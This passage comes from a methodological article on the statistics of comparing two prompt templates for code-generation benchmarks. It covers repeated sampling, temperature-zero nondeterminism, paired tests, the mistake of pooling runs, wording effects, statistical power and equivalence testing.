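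Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, seem to find the opposite. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, and on average a model got the same result in all five runs on 79.7% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one.

But these intervals are for a single model's pass rate, so they include all the variation in difficulty between problems. In Zhou and colleagues' median figures, 74% of that variance is data noise and 26% is prediction noise. In a paired comparison, data noise shrinks as the problems' chances of being solved under A and under B become more alike. On these figures, prediction noise becomes the larger part once the correlation between those chances exceeds about 0.66. The correlation should usually be higher than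 that for two templates used with one model, since mostly the same problems will be hard under both.

For this reason, prediction noise should usually outweigh data noise even more with two templates than with Wang's pairs of different models. But a template that helps only with string handling, or that breaks the output format on one type of problem, adds data noise because it has a large effect on a few problems and none on the rest.

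Two or three runs of each template are enough for a first estimate of the chance variation in the model's answers. The problem-level method computes share × (1 − share) × K/(K − 1) for each problem, where share is the fraction of its K answers that passed, and averages the results over the problems. This is better than using the variation in overall score between runs, which wastes most of the data. In Wang's example with 100 problems and five runs, the score-based estimate has about 500 times the variance of the problem-level one.

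The estimate of data noise also needs a correction, because the average of a few answers still contains some prediction noise. This makes the variance of the per-problem differences overstate the data noise, so the evaluator has to subtract from it the prediction variance divided by K, the number of answers per problem. Without this step, Wang's estimates of data noise on MATH500 from five answers per problem were off by about 70%, however many problems were used.

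### Averaging several answers per problem

With K answers per problem under each template, the prediction part of the variance shrinks by a factor of K while the data part stays the same:

$$SE^2=\frac{1}{N}\left[\text{data variance}+\frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\right]$$

Miller considers a case where the problems' chances of being solved are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. Compared with one answer per problem, the total variance falls by a third with two answers, by half with four and by five ninths with six. It can never fall by more than two thirds. Miller advises adding no more answers once the prediction variance contributes little to the total compared with the data variance.

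Paired differences leave more to gain. In the running example, the standard error of B's lead is 2.8 points. Suppose, in line with Wang's figures for MATH500, that prediction noise contributes twice as much to it as data noise:

| Answers per problem and template | Standard error for these 164 problems | Standard error for problems like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
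| 5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.2 |

Five answers would make the interval about 40% narrower, which also lowers the smallest difference the benchmark can detect. Generating ten answers instead of five would double the cost for a further reduction of 0.2 points.

New problems would be better still, because they reduce both kinds of noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways to spend a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, which has thousands of questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that put the calls into new questions first. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, and an evaluator who has used them all must repeat them or write more. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, for a single pass rate, repetition becomes the better use of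 money once a new verified problem costs more than about 3.5 generated answers, which is far less than a good programming problem costs.

Averaging over repeated runs measures the expected success of a single answer. Wang describes a case where this would mislead. One model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving each problem. The first averages 50% and the second 10%, but with a reliable checker and enough attempts, the second model would solve every problem. Similarly, a template that makes answers more uniform could score higher on pass@1 but do worse for anyone who generates many programs and keeps one that passes.

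### Why temperature zero is no cure

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so repeated runs at this setting can seem unnecessary.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise. In one example, a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers can't reduce data variance. The total variance is then the same as for a single answer at the original temperature (1/12 + 1/6), so the evaluator has gained no precision and can no longer gain any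 by repeating runs.

Wang's results for CRUXEval follow the same pattern. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Changing the temperature can also change the score. In another of Miller's examples, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from one third to 1, and moving to temperature zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%. Real changes can be larger. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. The result of comparing two templates at temperature zero may therefore not hold for people who use the model at its normal temperature.

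Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread between runs. One agent's scores on the same 500 problems still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. In two runs on a problem from the web framework Django, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next step differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

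Rounding can make a model give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on its order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in inference software this order depends on the shape of the calculation, which varies with the number of requests the server is processing together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is selected, and everything after that token may change. In a small experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same output alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts, but in a batch of eight copies the output differed from the 58th token on.

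Hardware and batch size can also change a model's answers, even at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9 points across 12 combinations of graphics chips and batch sizes at that setting. The variation almost vanished when the model ran with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Evaluators can choose 32-bit numbers if they run an open model themselves, but generally not if they use a commercial service.

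Customers often can't choose the temperature. *PerfArena* (2026), which compares the efficiency of code written by different models, requested temperature zero wherever it could, but only two of its 13 models ran at that setting. OpenAI and Anthropic accept only the default temperature for their reasoning models, and two other services ignored the requested temperature.

### Analysing several answers per problem

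The simplest correct analysis computes the share of the K answers that passed for each problem and template. It then subtracts A's share from B's to get one difference per problem. If B passes four out of five times on a problem and A passes once, the difference is 0.6. The test then uses 164 differences, regardless of the number of runs.

With more than about 100 problems, a paired t-test is adequate. It divides the average difference per problem by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 164 differences divided by √164. A permutation test makes weaker assumptions, but it has to swap the labels on all the answers to a problem together, because swapping them one by one would treat each answer as a separate problem.

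Wilcoxon's signed-rank test is another common choice. It drops the problems with no difference, ranks the rest by the size of the difference, and compares the ranks of B's wins with those of A's wins. Extreme values affect it less, but it doesn't test the difference in pass rates. Suppose B raises the chance of success by 10 points on 60 problems and lowers it by 60 points on ten others. The average change is zero, but Wilcoxon's test favors B with a p-value of about 0.0002 because B has many more wins. The t-test or the permutation test suits claims about pass rates better.

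A mixed-effects logistic model uses the individual answers and allows for the fact that some belong to the same problem:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{1-P(\text{pass})}=\alpha+\beta x+u_i+v_i x$$

Here x is 0 for template A and 1 for B, and β is B's typical advantage. The term u_i makes problem i easier or harder under both templates, while v_i makes B's advantage larger or smaller on that problem. Researchers sometimes leave out v_i, which makes B's advantage in the model the same on every problem, on the log-odds scale. The standard error then leaves out most of the data noise in the difference between templates. Messing's model includes a term like v_i for each combination of item and prompt.

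The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends such models partly because they also estimate how hard each problem is and where the variance comes from. They are useful when problems have unequal numbers of answers, or when the evaluator wants to include several models at once. For two templates with five answers each, they add little to a permutation test and give the evaluator more ways to make a mistake. The result is in log-odds, which the evaluator has to convert back into points. When four fifths of the problems always pass or always fail, as in Zhou and colleagues' data, the estimates can depend heavily on the assumed distribution of u_i.

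A program can also be scored by the share of unit tests it passes, so that passing three tests out of four gives 0.75. The evaluator still averages the scores for each problem and compares the averages. The formula p(1 − p)/N for the squared standard error no longer applies, and usually gives too large a value for fractional scores.

The individual tests are no more independent than repeated answers, because one syntax error can fail them all. As a result, the share of tests passed can favor one model while pass@1 favors the other. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, changed a small model's training, which raised its pass@1 on one benchmark from 36.8% to 44.4% but lowered the share of tests passed from 48.0% to 46.6%. They suggest that the modified model solved more tasks completely but made more syntax errors on the others.

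Problems that come in groups add another level. The evaluator first averages the answers to each problem, then adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. Miller's paired clustered standard error is

$$SE=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group}}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where d_i is now the measured difference on problem i, and d̄ is the average over all N problems. If a group's deviations all point the same way, they reinforce each other and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel. A permutation test can do the same by swapping the labels of a whole group at once. *PerfArena* has a clear case for grouping, since its models solve each programming problem in seven languages. For 89.7% of the combinations of model and problem, the verdict was the same in all seven. Its bootstrap accordingly draws whole problems, with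 all seven languages attached.

### Repeats counted as new problems

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends repeating experiments and lists McNemar's test among suitable tests for pass/fail outcomes. Both recommendations are sound, but entering all the repeats into McNemar's test is a mistake if the claim is about problems in general.

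Suppose the evaluator in the running example runs each template ten times, and the model gives identical answers each time. Pooling the runs changes the discordant counts from 7 against 14 to 70 against 140, and the exact p-value falls from 0.19 to 0.0000016. The repeats confirm that B's lead on these 164 problems isn't due to chance in the model's sampling. But they add no information about other problems, because the evaluator still has only 21 discordant ones. If the evaluator instead averages the runs for each problem, the differences are the same as in the first run, and the p-value stays at 0.19.

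Real answers vary, so the error is usually less extreme. With the noise ratio used in the table above, pooling ten runs still makes the standard error about 1.7 times too small. Two templates that are equally good on average would then show a "significant" difference about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

Zhou and colleagues measured how pooling five runs affects the intervals for single pass rates. The intervals were about half as wide as they should be for new problems. They were about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems in the benchmark, because they included differences in difficulty between problems, which don't matter when the problems are fixed.

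Giagnorio and colleagues pooled repeated runs when they tested ways to help models write Gleam and MoonBit, two programming languages so new that models have seen very little code in them. Each model attempted each task ten times, so for one benchmark of 154 tasks, they ran McNemar's test on 1,540 results per technique, as if there had been 1,540 tasks. They also corrected for multiple comparisons and reported odds ratios, here the number of discordant results that favor one technique divided by the number that favor the other.

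Most of their large effects would remain significant under a proper analysis. Adding five examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's pass rate in Gleam from 7.60% to 15.45%, with an odds ratio of 8.56. These figures imply 137 discordant results in favor of the examples and 16 against, for a χ² of 95.7. Pooling K runs can inflate χ² by at most a factor of K, which happens when all the runs are identical. Dividing by ten, the number of runs, leaves 9.6, which still gives p = 0.002.

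Some of the smaller effects are less certain. Among the gains that Giagnorio and colleagues call significant, the lowest odds ratio is 1.21, for the change in training. Judging by the arithmetic, this is probably the rise from 42.08% to 45.27% on 355 MoonBit tasks. That rise implies that roughly 652 results improved and 539 worsened, which gives a χ² of 10.7 and p = 0.001. The correct p-value would be 0.30 in the worst case, and close to 0.05 with the noise ratio from the table. Giagnorio and colleagues have published the models' answers, so averaging the ten results for each task would show whether the gain is significant.

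Their test is, if anything, too cautious for a claim about these particular tasks. But they conclude that the training method helps with such languages in general, which makes the tasks a sample from a larger set. That conclusion still looks safe, because the average gain was 12 points. Readers can apply the same check to other studies that pool ten runs. A χ² above 38.4, ten times the usual threshold of 3.84, remains significant even if all ten runs gave identical results, provided that enough separate problems are discordant for the normal approximation to hold.

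## Whether a result belongs to the template or to the technique

Template B has the model write a plan before the code. An evaluator who finds that B beats A could claim that B's specific text works better than A's, or that asking for a plan works better than not asking for one. Researchers who study prompting usually want to make the claim about planning, because their readers will write their own templates. The tests described so far support only the claim about the two specific texts.

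Another evaluator who wanted the model to plan would have worded the request differently, perhaps asking for numbered steps or putting the request before the problem. Each wording would have its own pass rate, so template B is a sample of one for a claim about planning, however many problems and runs the evaluator adds.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) notes that psychologists have a name for this mistake, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Herbert Clark used in 1973. Researchers tested a few words or sentences and then drew conclusions about language in general. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model that treats the words as a random sample.

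The mixed-effects model for repeated answers can also include a term for each template's wording. Let β be the average advantage of asking for a plan, and let w_A and w_B be how far each template's wording performs above or below the average for its technique. With one template per technique, we can estimate only the sum β + w_B − w_A. Collecting more answers makes that estimate more precise, but it can't separate β from the effects of wording.

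### Why more problems do not help

Messing builds this idea into a framework called total evaluation error. It treats each choice that an evaluator could reasonably have made differently, such as the problems, the wording or the model that grades the answers, as a possible source of error. For the pass rate of one technique on one model, with automatic tests as the grader, a simplified version of the formula is

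$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{problem}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{problem}\times\text{wording}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{NVK}$$

N is the number of problems, V the number of wordings and K the number of answers to each problem under each wording. The third term covers wordings that help on some problems and hurt on others. Increasing N shrinks every term except the second, which shrinks only as V increases.

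As an illustration, suppose that rewording alone moves a template's true pass rate with a standard deviation of 2 points. B's lead then contains two such deviations, one from each template, and its standard error rises from 2.8 points to

$$\sqrt{2.8^2+2^2+2^2}=4.0\text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the advantage of planning runs from about −3.5 to +12 points. With five wordings per technique, each wording term falls to 2²/5 and the standard error is 3.1 points.

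Five wordings need not cost more than one. The evaluator can use each wording on a fifth of the problems, so that the model still answers each problem once per technique. Under the noise ratio assumed earlier, where prediction noise contributes twice as much to the standard error as data noise, the options on 164 problems compare as follows:

| Wordings per technique | Answers per problem and technique | Standard error for the technique |
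|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.0 points |
| 1 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 5, each on a fifth of the problems | 1 | 3.1 |
| 5, each on every problem | 5 | 2.1 |

Splitting the problems among five wordings does slightly better than running one wording five times, at a fifth of the cost.

A larger benchmark makes this mistake more likely if the evaluator ignores the effect of wording. Suppose that planning makes no difference on average and the evaluator tests one wording of each technique. A paired test would then find a statistically significant effect of planning 17% of the time with 164 problems, about a third of the time with 500, and 73% of the time with 5,000. The difference between the two texts would be real, but it would come from their wording. Even with unlimited problems, the standard error of the technique's estimated effect would be 2.8 points, so B would need a lead of about 5.5 points for the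 evaluator to attribute it to the technique.

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had language models judge the same pairs and calculated 95% intervals from one judge and one wording of its instructions. The intervals performed reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the right value only 78% of the time. Both the choice of judge and the wording contributed to this shortfall.

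### How much rewording changes scores

The 2 points are an assumption, and studies disagree about the real figure. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, report some of the largest effects on code. They made 99 variants of the template for each of eight benchmark tasks. They used GPT-4o to generate small edits, such as paraphrasing a sentence, changing the capitals in a heading or replacing a line break with symbols, and checked by hand that the meaning stayed similar. They then tested ten open models, with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, on each task with all 100 versions of its template.

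Some small edits had large effects. In one test-writing task, changing "Your test method should begin with:" to "Initiate your test method with:" in the template cut CodeLlama-13B's score from 78% to 46% but raised Mistral-7B's from 50% to 55%.

The study's summary figures are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues call a variation substantial if the original template's score lies more than one standard deviation from the average of the 100, which happened in 24% of model-task combinations. But about 32% of values in any normal distribution lie that far out, even if the standard deviation is tiny. In 39% of the combinations, the best template beat the original by more than 10% of the original score, but the best of 100 noisy scores is partly due to luck.

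A follow-up experiment by Pan and colleagues is more convincing. They ran every template on one task five times at each of five temperatures. For all ten models, the templates' results differed by more than chance variation between runs could explain.

The best templates for one model were rarely the best for another. Pan and colleagues compared the top ten templates for each pair of models and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. The average was between 5% and 12%, depending on the task, while two random lists of ten would give about 5%. Rankings of the models were more stable. Agreement between templates was strong or nearly strong on seven of the eight tasks and poor on the eighth, defect detection.

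These results come from small models of 2025 and earlier, and none of the tasks involves writing a program that solves a stated problem. Pan and colleagues left out HumanEval because its prompts are too simple to vary much. They also ran GPT-4o-mini with ten templates, chosen partly because those templates had changed the open models' scores the most. On six of the eight tasks, no variant improved on the original score by more than 1.2%.

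On HumanEval+, the effects look smaller. Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, test a method that generates ten programs, has the model describe what each one does, and uses the descriptions to choose a program. They tried three wordings of the request for a description, with two small models on two benchmarks. The largest gap between the best and worst wording was 2.6 points, on HumanEval+, and the gaps for the other three combinations of model and benchmark were at most 2.1. The standard deviations across wordings were 0.8 to 1.4 points. The study did not vary the request for code, and rewording that might have a larger effect.

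The method beat both rival methods under all three wordings, but by varying amounts. In one case, it led the better rival by 2.7 points with the default wording and by 0.6 with the least successful wording. The results are therefore better evidence that the method helps than of how much it helps.

Messing's results on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, also suggest that wording has a small effect. Average accuracy under four wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and all the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. On a safety benchmark, the wording of the grader's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%, although another 12.4% came from graders reacting differently to the same wordings.

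By contrast, Messing cites *Brittlebench* (2026) as finding that changes that preserve a prompt's meaning explain nearly half of the variance in performance. *Brittlebench* reports that the effect persists across model sizes and reasoning settings and can change the ranking of models.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts as a rewording. Messing tried a fifth wording on MMLU that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers were cut off before the model had chosen a letter. Counting these as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded that wording because it changes the answer format. Code templates carry the same risk if a variant leads to output that the extractor can't parse correctly.

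The percentages also depend on the comparison. Messing's 2.7% describes an average over four wordings; with only one wording, the share would be about 10%. Most of the remaining variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions, which a paired comparison largely removes. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, puts the effect of the prompt at about 14% of the spread between models. This corresponds to a typical range of 3.4 points per model on a 100-point scale, nearly as much as B's lead over A.

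A study of techniques does better to compare the differences between wordings with the differences between the techniques themselves. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) makes this comparison for models that play the participants in psychology experiments. Across four tests, results varied by 1.3 to 13.3 points among three wordings of one prompt design, and by 3.2 to 24.4 points among four different designs. The range was wider among designs in every test, but in one test it was 3.2 points, compared with 2.4 among wordings. Four wordings of a single design would be expected to have a wider range than three, by nearly as much as the gap in that test, so the designs there may not differ at all.

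There is still little direct evidence on code from current models. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) varied the style of the request and the way users introduced themselves, and found little difference in pass rates. Coding agents seem more sensitive to the scaffold around the model, which Messing counts as part of the prompt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, changing the scaffold shifted models' scores relative to one another with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

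For a template that works properly and asks for a single function, 1 point therefore seems a more realistic guess than 2. The standard error in the running example would then be 3.1 points instead of 2.8, and the small number of problems would contribute far more to it than the wording. On 5,000 problems, the wording would contribute most of the error, and a technique tested with one template would still need a lead of nearly 3 points.

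### Measuring it with several wordings

An evaluator can estimate the wording effect directly by scoring several wordings of the same technique. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measures prompt sensitivity as the standard deviation of accuracy across templates. On a small benchmark, this standard deviation also includes prediction noise. With the noise assumed in the table, single-run scores on 164 problems would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points even if all the wordings were equally good. If wording alone produced a standard deviation of 2 points, the observed value would be 2.7. As with data noise, the evaluator has to subtract the prediction variance from the observed variance.

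*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) is a good example of a design with several wordings. It found that three instructions made coding agents reason for longer: to compare several approaches, to think very deeply, and to be certain of the result. To check whether this depended on the exact text, Weinberger and Hozez wrote four versions of each instruction and ran them with three models on six tasks, three times each. They also included control texts of similar length.

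Every version of every instruction increased the number of reasoning tokens on all three models, while the control texts changed it by at most 5%. That supports a claim about the techniques, at least for these models and tasks. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. A concise request to compare approaches tripled the number of reasoning tokens, and a verbose one multiplied it by 6.7. Four wordings were enough to show an effect this large, but a difference of a few points in pass rate would need more.

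Testing a technique on more models doesn't replace testing more wordings of it. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) compares a generic prompt for editing code with one that explicitly asks the model to preserve the original. In 13 comparisons with Claude and Gemini models, the explicit prompt raised pass@1 every time, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points. This is good evidence that the explicit text works on many models, but all 13 comparisons use the same two texts, so a lucky phrase could have helped in each of them. The study tests other wordings of the instruction on only one model, Qwen3-14B.

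The wordings must be versions of the same technique. Messing requires them to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring. Asking for an immediate answer and asking for step-by-step reasoning therefore count as different techniques in this framework, and averaging over them would hide the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

Who writes the templates also matters. Many studies have one language model paraphrase one original, which takes little effort but probably produces less variety than several people writing independently. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of models that turn text into numbers for search, acknowledges this limitation of its own 40 or so prompts per task. An estimate based on paraphrases may therefore understate how much results would vary across templates that other people will write.

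If B's template is A's text plus a sentence about planning, the evaluator can reword the shared text in the same way for both. The effect of that wording then largely cancels, as problem difficulty does, so wording adds less noise than in the illustration. Each pair of templates gives one difference in pass rate. An evaluator who only counts which template wins each pair needs at least six pairs, as with discordant problems.

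For the full analysis, a mixed-effects model can treat both problems and wordings as random effects. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025), a study of product recommendations, instead gives each prompt its own fixed effect. That is a sound way to find which of the tested prompts did best, but the p-values don't apply to other wordings of the same techniques.

### When one text is enough

A practitioner who will put only one template into their product might object that if B solves more problems than A, it doesn't matter whether the credit belongs to planning or to a lucky phrase. *One prompt is not enough* similarly argues that variation between prompts threatens benchmarks but can help in practice, since a user can look for a wording that works well.

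The objection is right as long as the practitioner uses the exact text that was tested, with the same model and settings, on problems like those in the benchmark. The standard error for B's lead is then 2.8 points, with nothing added for variation in wording. Testing five versions of B and averaging the results would answer the wrong question, because the practitioner will use only one version.

Teams often change the template or replace the model within months. They add house rules to the template, translate it or shorten it, and each change produces a new text. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* cite Sclar and colleagues' finding that the performance of prompt formats correlates only weakly between models, and Pan and colleagues' top-ten lists barely overlapped. A practitioner who knows only that one text scored higher on last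 year's model has to test again. Evidence from several wordings and models would at least give them a reason to keep asking the model for a plan.

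## What a non-significant result shows

B's lead in the running example is not significant, but that doesn't show that the templates perform equally well. The 95% interval for B's advantage runs from −1.2 to +9.7 points.

A 95% interval that excludes zero shows that the templates differ. An interval that contains only differences too small to matter shows that they are equal for practical purposes. The interval here includes both zero and differences large enough to matter, so it shows neither.

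A high p-value can result from equal performance or from too little evidence. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of choosing the eight frames of a video that a model sees before it answers a question. Two methods of spacing the frames evenly each gave 46.2% correct answers on 900 questions. Each led to correct answers on 83 questions where the other didn't, so the p-value is 1. The 90% interval for the difference is −2.3 to +2.3 points, narrow enough to call the methods equivalent within 3 points. A tie on 200 questions with the same rate of disagreement would also have a p-value of 1, but its interval would be about ±5 points.

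### Power and the minimum detectable difference

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presented evidence that underpowered experiments were common in natural language processing research.

For pass/fail results, power depends on how many problems are discordant, meaning solved with one template but not the other. If the true difference is small, the paired standard error is about √(d/N), where d is the discordant share and N is the number of problems.

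A lead is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If B's true advantage were exactly that large, chance would push the measured lead below the threshold half the time. A normal variable stays above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so for 80% power the true advantage has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

$$\text{minimum detectable difference}=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}=2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

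When 13% of the problems are discordant, as in the running example, the minimum detectable difference is 7.8 points on 164 problems, 4.5 on 500 and 3.2 on 1,000. It is 8.2 points on FrontierCode, 9.4 on DeepSWE and 11.6 on FrontierBench, although the normal approximation is rough for sets that small. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many problems.

The exact test gives almost the same answer for the example. With 21 discordant problems, it requires a split of at least 16 to 5 for significance. B reaches that 80% of the time if it wins 81% of discordant problems in the long run, or 17 out of 21. That is a lead of 13 problems, or 7.9 percentage points. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups of people fairly, includes the same kind of calculation, in which a 75-to-25 split becomes detectable only at about 30 discordant pairs.

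An evaluator who has no earlier results to estimate d from can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who measured the variance of the difference between two models and found that it is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate of one of them. For a pass rate of 80%, the rule gives 16%, so the minimum detectable difference on 164 problems is 8.7 points.

### Miller's formula for the number of problems

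Miller gives a formula for the number of problems n that also covers repeated answers:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the data variance of the difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per problem. For a 5% threshold and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. With one pass/fail answer per problem, the sum in the brackets roughly equals the discordant share, and the formula is the previous one solved for N.

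In Miller's first example, with no prediction noise and an ω² of 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. He derives the 1/9 from two sets of evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5, but those assumptions give 1/12 and about 727 questions. The advice still suits template comparisons, because detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,100 problems when 13% are discordant and there is one answer to each.

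The second example has 198 questions, the same ω² and a prediction variance of 1/6 for each model. Increasing the answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In the running example, averaging five answers per question would lower the minimum detectable difference from 7.8 to about 4.7 points, under the noise ratio assumed earlier.

### Significance thresholds are lower

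For HumanEval, Wang gives minimum detectable differences of 11 points for an unpaired test, 8 for a paired test, and 2 to 4 for a paired test on averaged answers. These figures are too small, because Wang's table defines them as the differences needed for p < 0.05, which is 1.96 standard errors. A difference that a test would find 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, or about 1.4 times as large. That is roughly 16 points unpaired, 11 paired, and 3 to 6 paired and averaged. If the true difference were 8 points, only about half of all paired comparisons would be significant.

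*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of when AI agents can correct their own errors, gives 10 points as the minimum detectable effect for 60 tasks, because the exact test cannot reach significance unless one method solves at least six tasks that the other fails. But a true improvement of 10 points would produce six or more such tasks only 56% of the time, even if the new method never failed a task that the old one solved.

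Power calculations are most useful before an experiment, for a difference that the evaluator considers important in practice. Calculating power from the observed lead adds nothing, because the result is only the p-value in another form. This calculation gives 34% for B's lead of 4.3 points, and 50% for any result with p = 0.05.

Kotawala warns against using such figures to argue that a ranking is true or false, and instead asks how many questions it would take to detect a gap of the observed size. Detecting B's lead would take about 540 problems, and 164 is 30% of that. The leaderboard comparison whose p-value was 0.049 or 0.054, depending on the version of the test, had about half the questions it needed.

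### Why weak tests exaggerate

A test with little power misses most real differences, and it exaggerates those it finds. With a standard error of 2.8 points, B's measured lead has to reach about 5.5 points to be significant. If B's true advantage is 2 points, any significant lead will be at least 2.7 times the true advantage.

| B's true advantage | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant lead | Exaggeration |
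|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 11% | 6.8 points | 3.4 times |
| 4 points | 30% | 7.3 points | 1.8 times |
| 5.5 points | 50% | 7.7 points | 1.4 times |
| 7.8 points | 80% | 8.8 points | 1.1 times |

The average lead among significant results hardly depends on B's true advantage. A reader who sees a significant 7-point gain on 164 problems therefore learns that B is probably better, but not whether by 2 points or by 7. When B's true advantage is 2 points, about 3% of significant results favor A.

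*Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) describes these two problems using terms from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin: a Type M error exaggerates the magnitude of an effect, and a Type S error gets its sign wrong. In one example, the estimates averaged about five times the true effect, and 6% of the significant ones had the wrong sign. Exaggerated estimates also spoil the planning of later studies, according to the paper. Someone who reads about a 7-point gain and chooses enough problems to detect 7 points will have far too few if the real gain is 2.

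The same shrinkage affects any result that researchers follow up because it looked large. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether training a model on harmful medical advice makes it behave worse in other ways. Kaplan measured seven kinds of behavior in a preliminary run and chose the two that changed most for the main study. One of them fell by about 18 points in the preliminary run but by 12 on a new and larger set of questions. Similarly, the video study's best combination of frame selection and added speech transcripts led the baseline by 6.5 points on 200 questions but by 1.7 on the full set of 900.

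### Scores near the ceiling

When a model already solves almost every problem, few problems can be discordant, meaning solved with one template but not the other. The minimum detectable difference gets smaller in percentage points, but the room for improvement shrinks faster.

If a model solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems with template A, the minimum detectable difference by Wang's rule of thumb is 5 points, or 25 problems. Template B would have to solve a quarter of the 100 problems that A leaves unsolved, without failing any that A solves. If A solves 96%, the minimum detectable difference falls to 2.5 points, or 12 problems, but B would have to solve 60% of the 20 that remain. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that many of those 20 may be impossible to solve properly. B could therefore have a sizeable real advantage on harder work without the test detecting it.

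On smaller benchmarks, template A can leave too few unsolved problems for template B to show a significant improvement. If a model solves 157 of HumanEval's 164 problems with A, only seven remain. Under the exact test, B's lead is significant only if the model solves at least six of those seven with B and still solves all of the other 157.

A test will detect a template that lowers a nearly perfect score sooner than one that raises it. The smallest change a test can detect also depends on the starting score. One of Kaplan's models gave the desired answer to about 95% of the questions about self-interest when it could reason first, and the smallest detectable change was about 3 points. For models that started at 63% to 85%, the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points.

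### Two one-sided tests

To show that two templates are equivalent, the evaluator has to reject the null hypothesis that they differ by at least a certain margin, instead of the usual null hypothesis that they don't differ. This equivalence margin is the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and the evaluator fixes it in advance.

The standard procedure for showing equivalence is two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of 3 points, the evaluator tests the hypothesis that A is better by 3 points or more, and separately the hypothesis that B is. The evaluator may call the templates equivalent only after rejecting both hypotheses at the 5% level.

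In the running example, the first test succeeds. B's observed lead of 4.3 points is 7.3 points, or 2.6 standard errors, away from a 3-point advantage for A, which gives p = 0.004. The second test fails, with p = 0.68, because B's observed lead is above 3 points.

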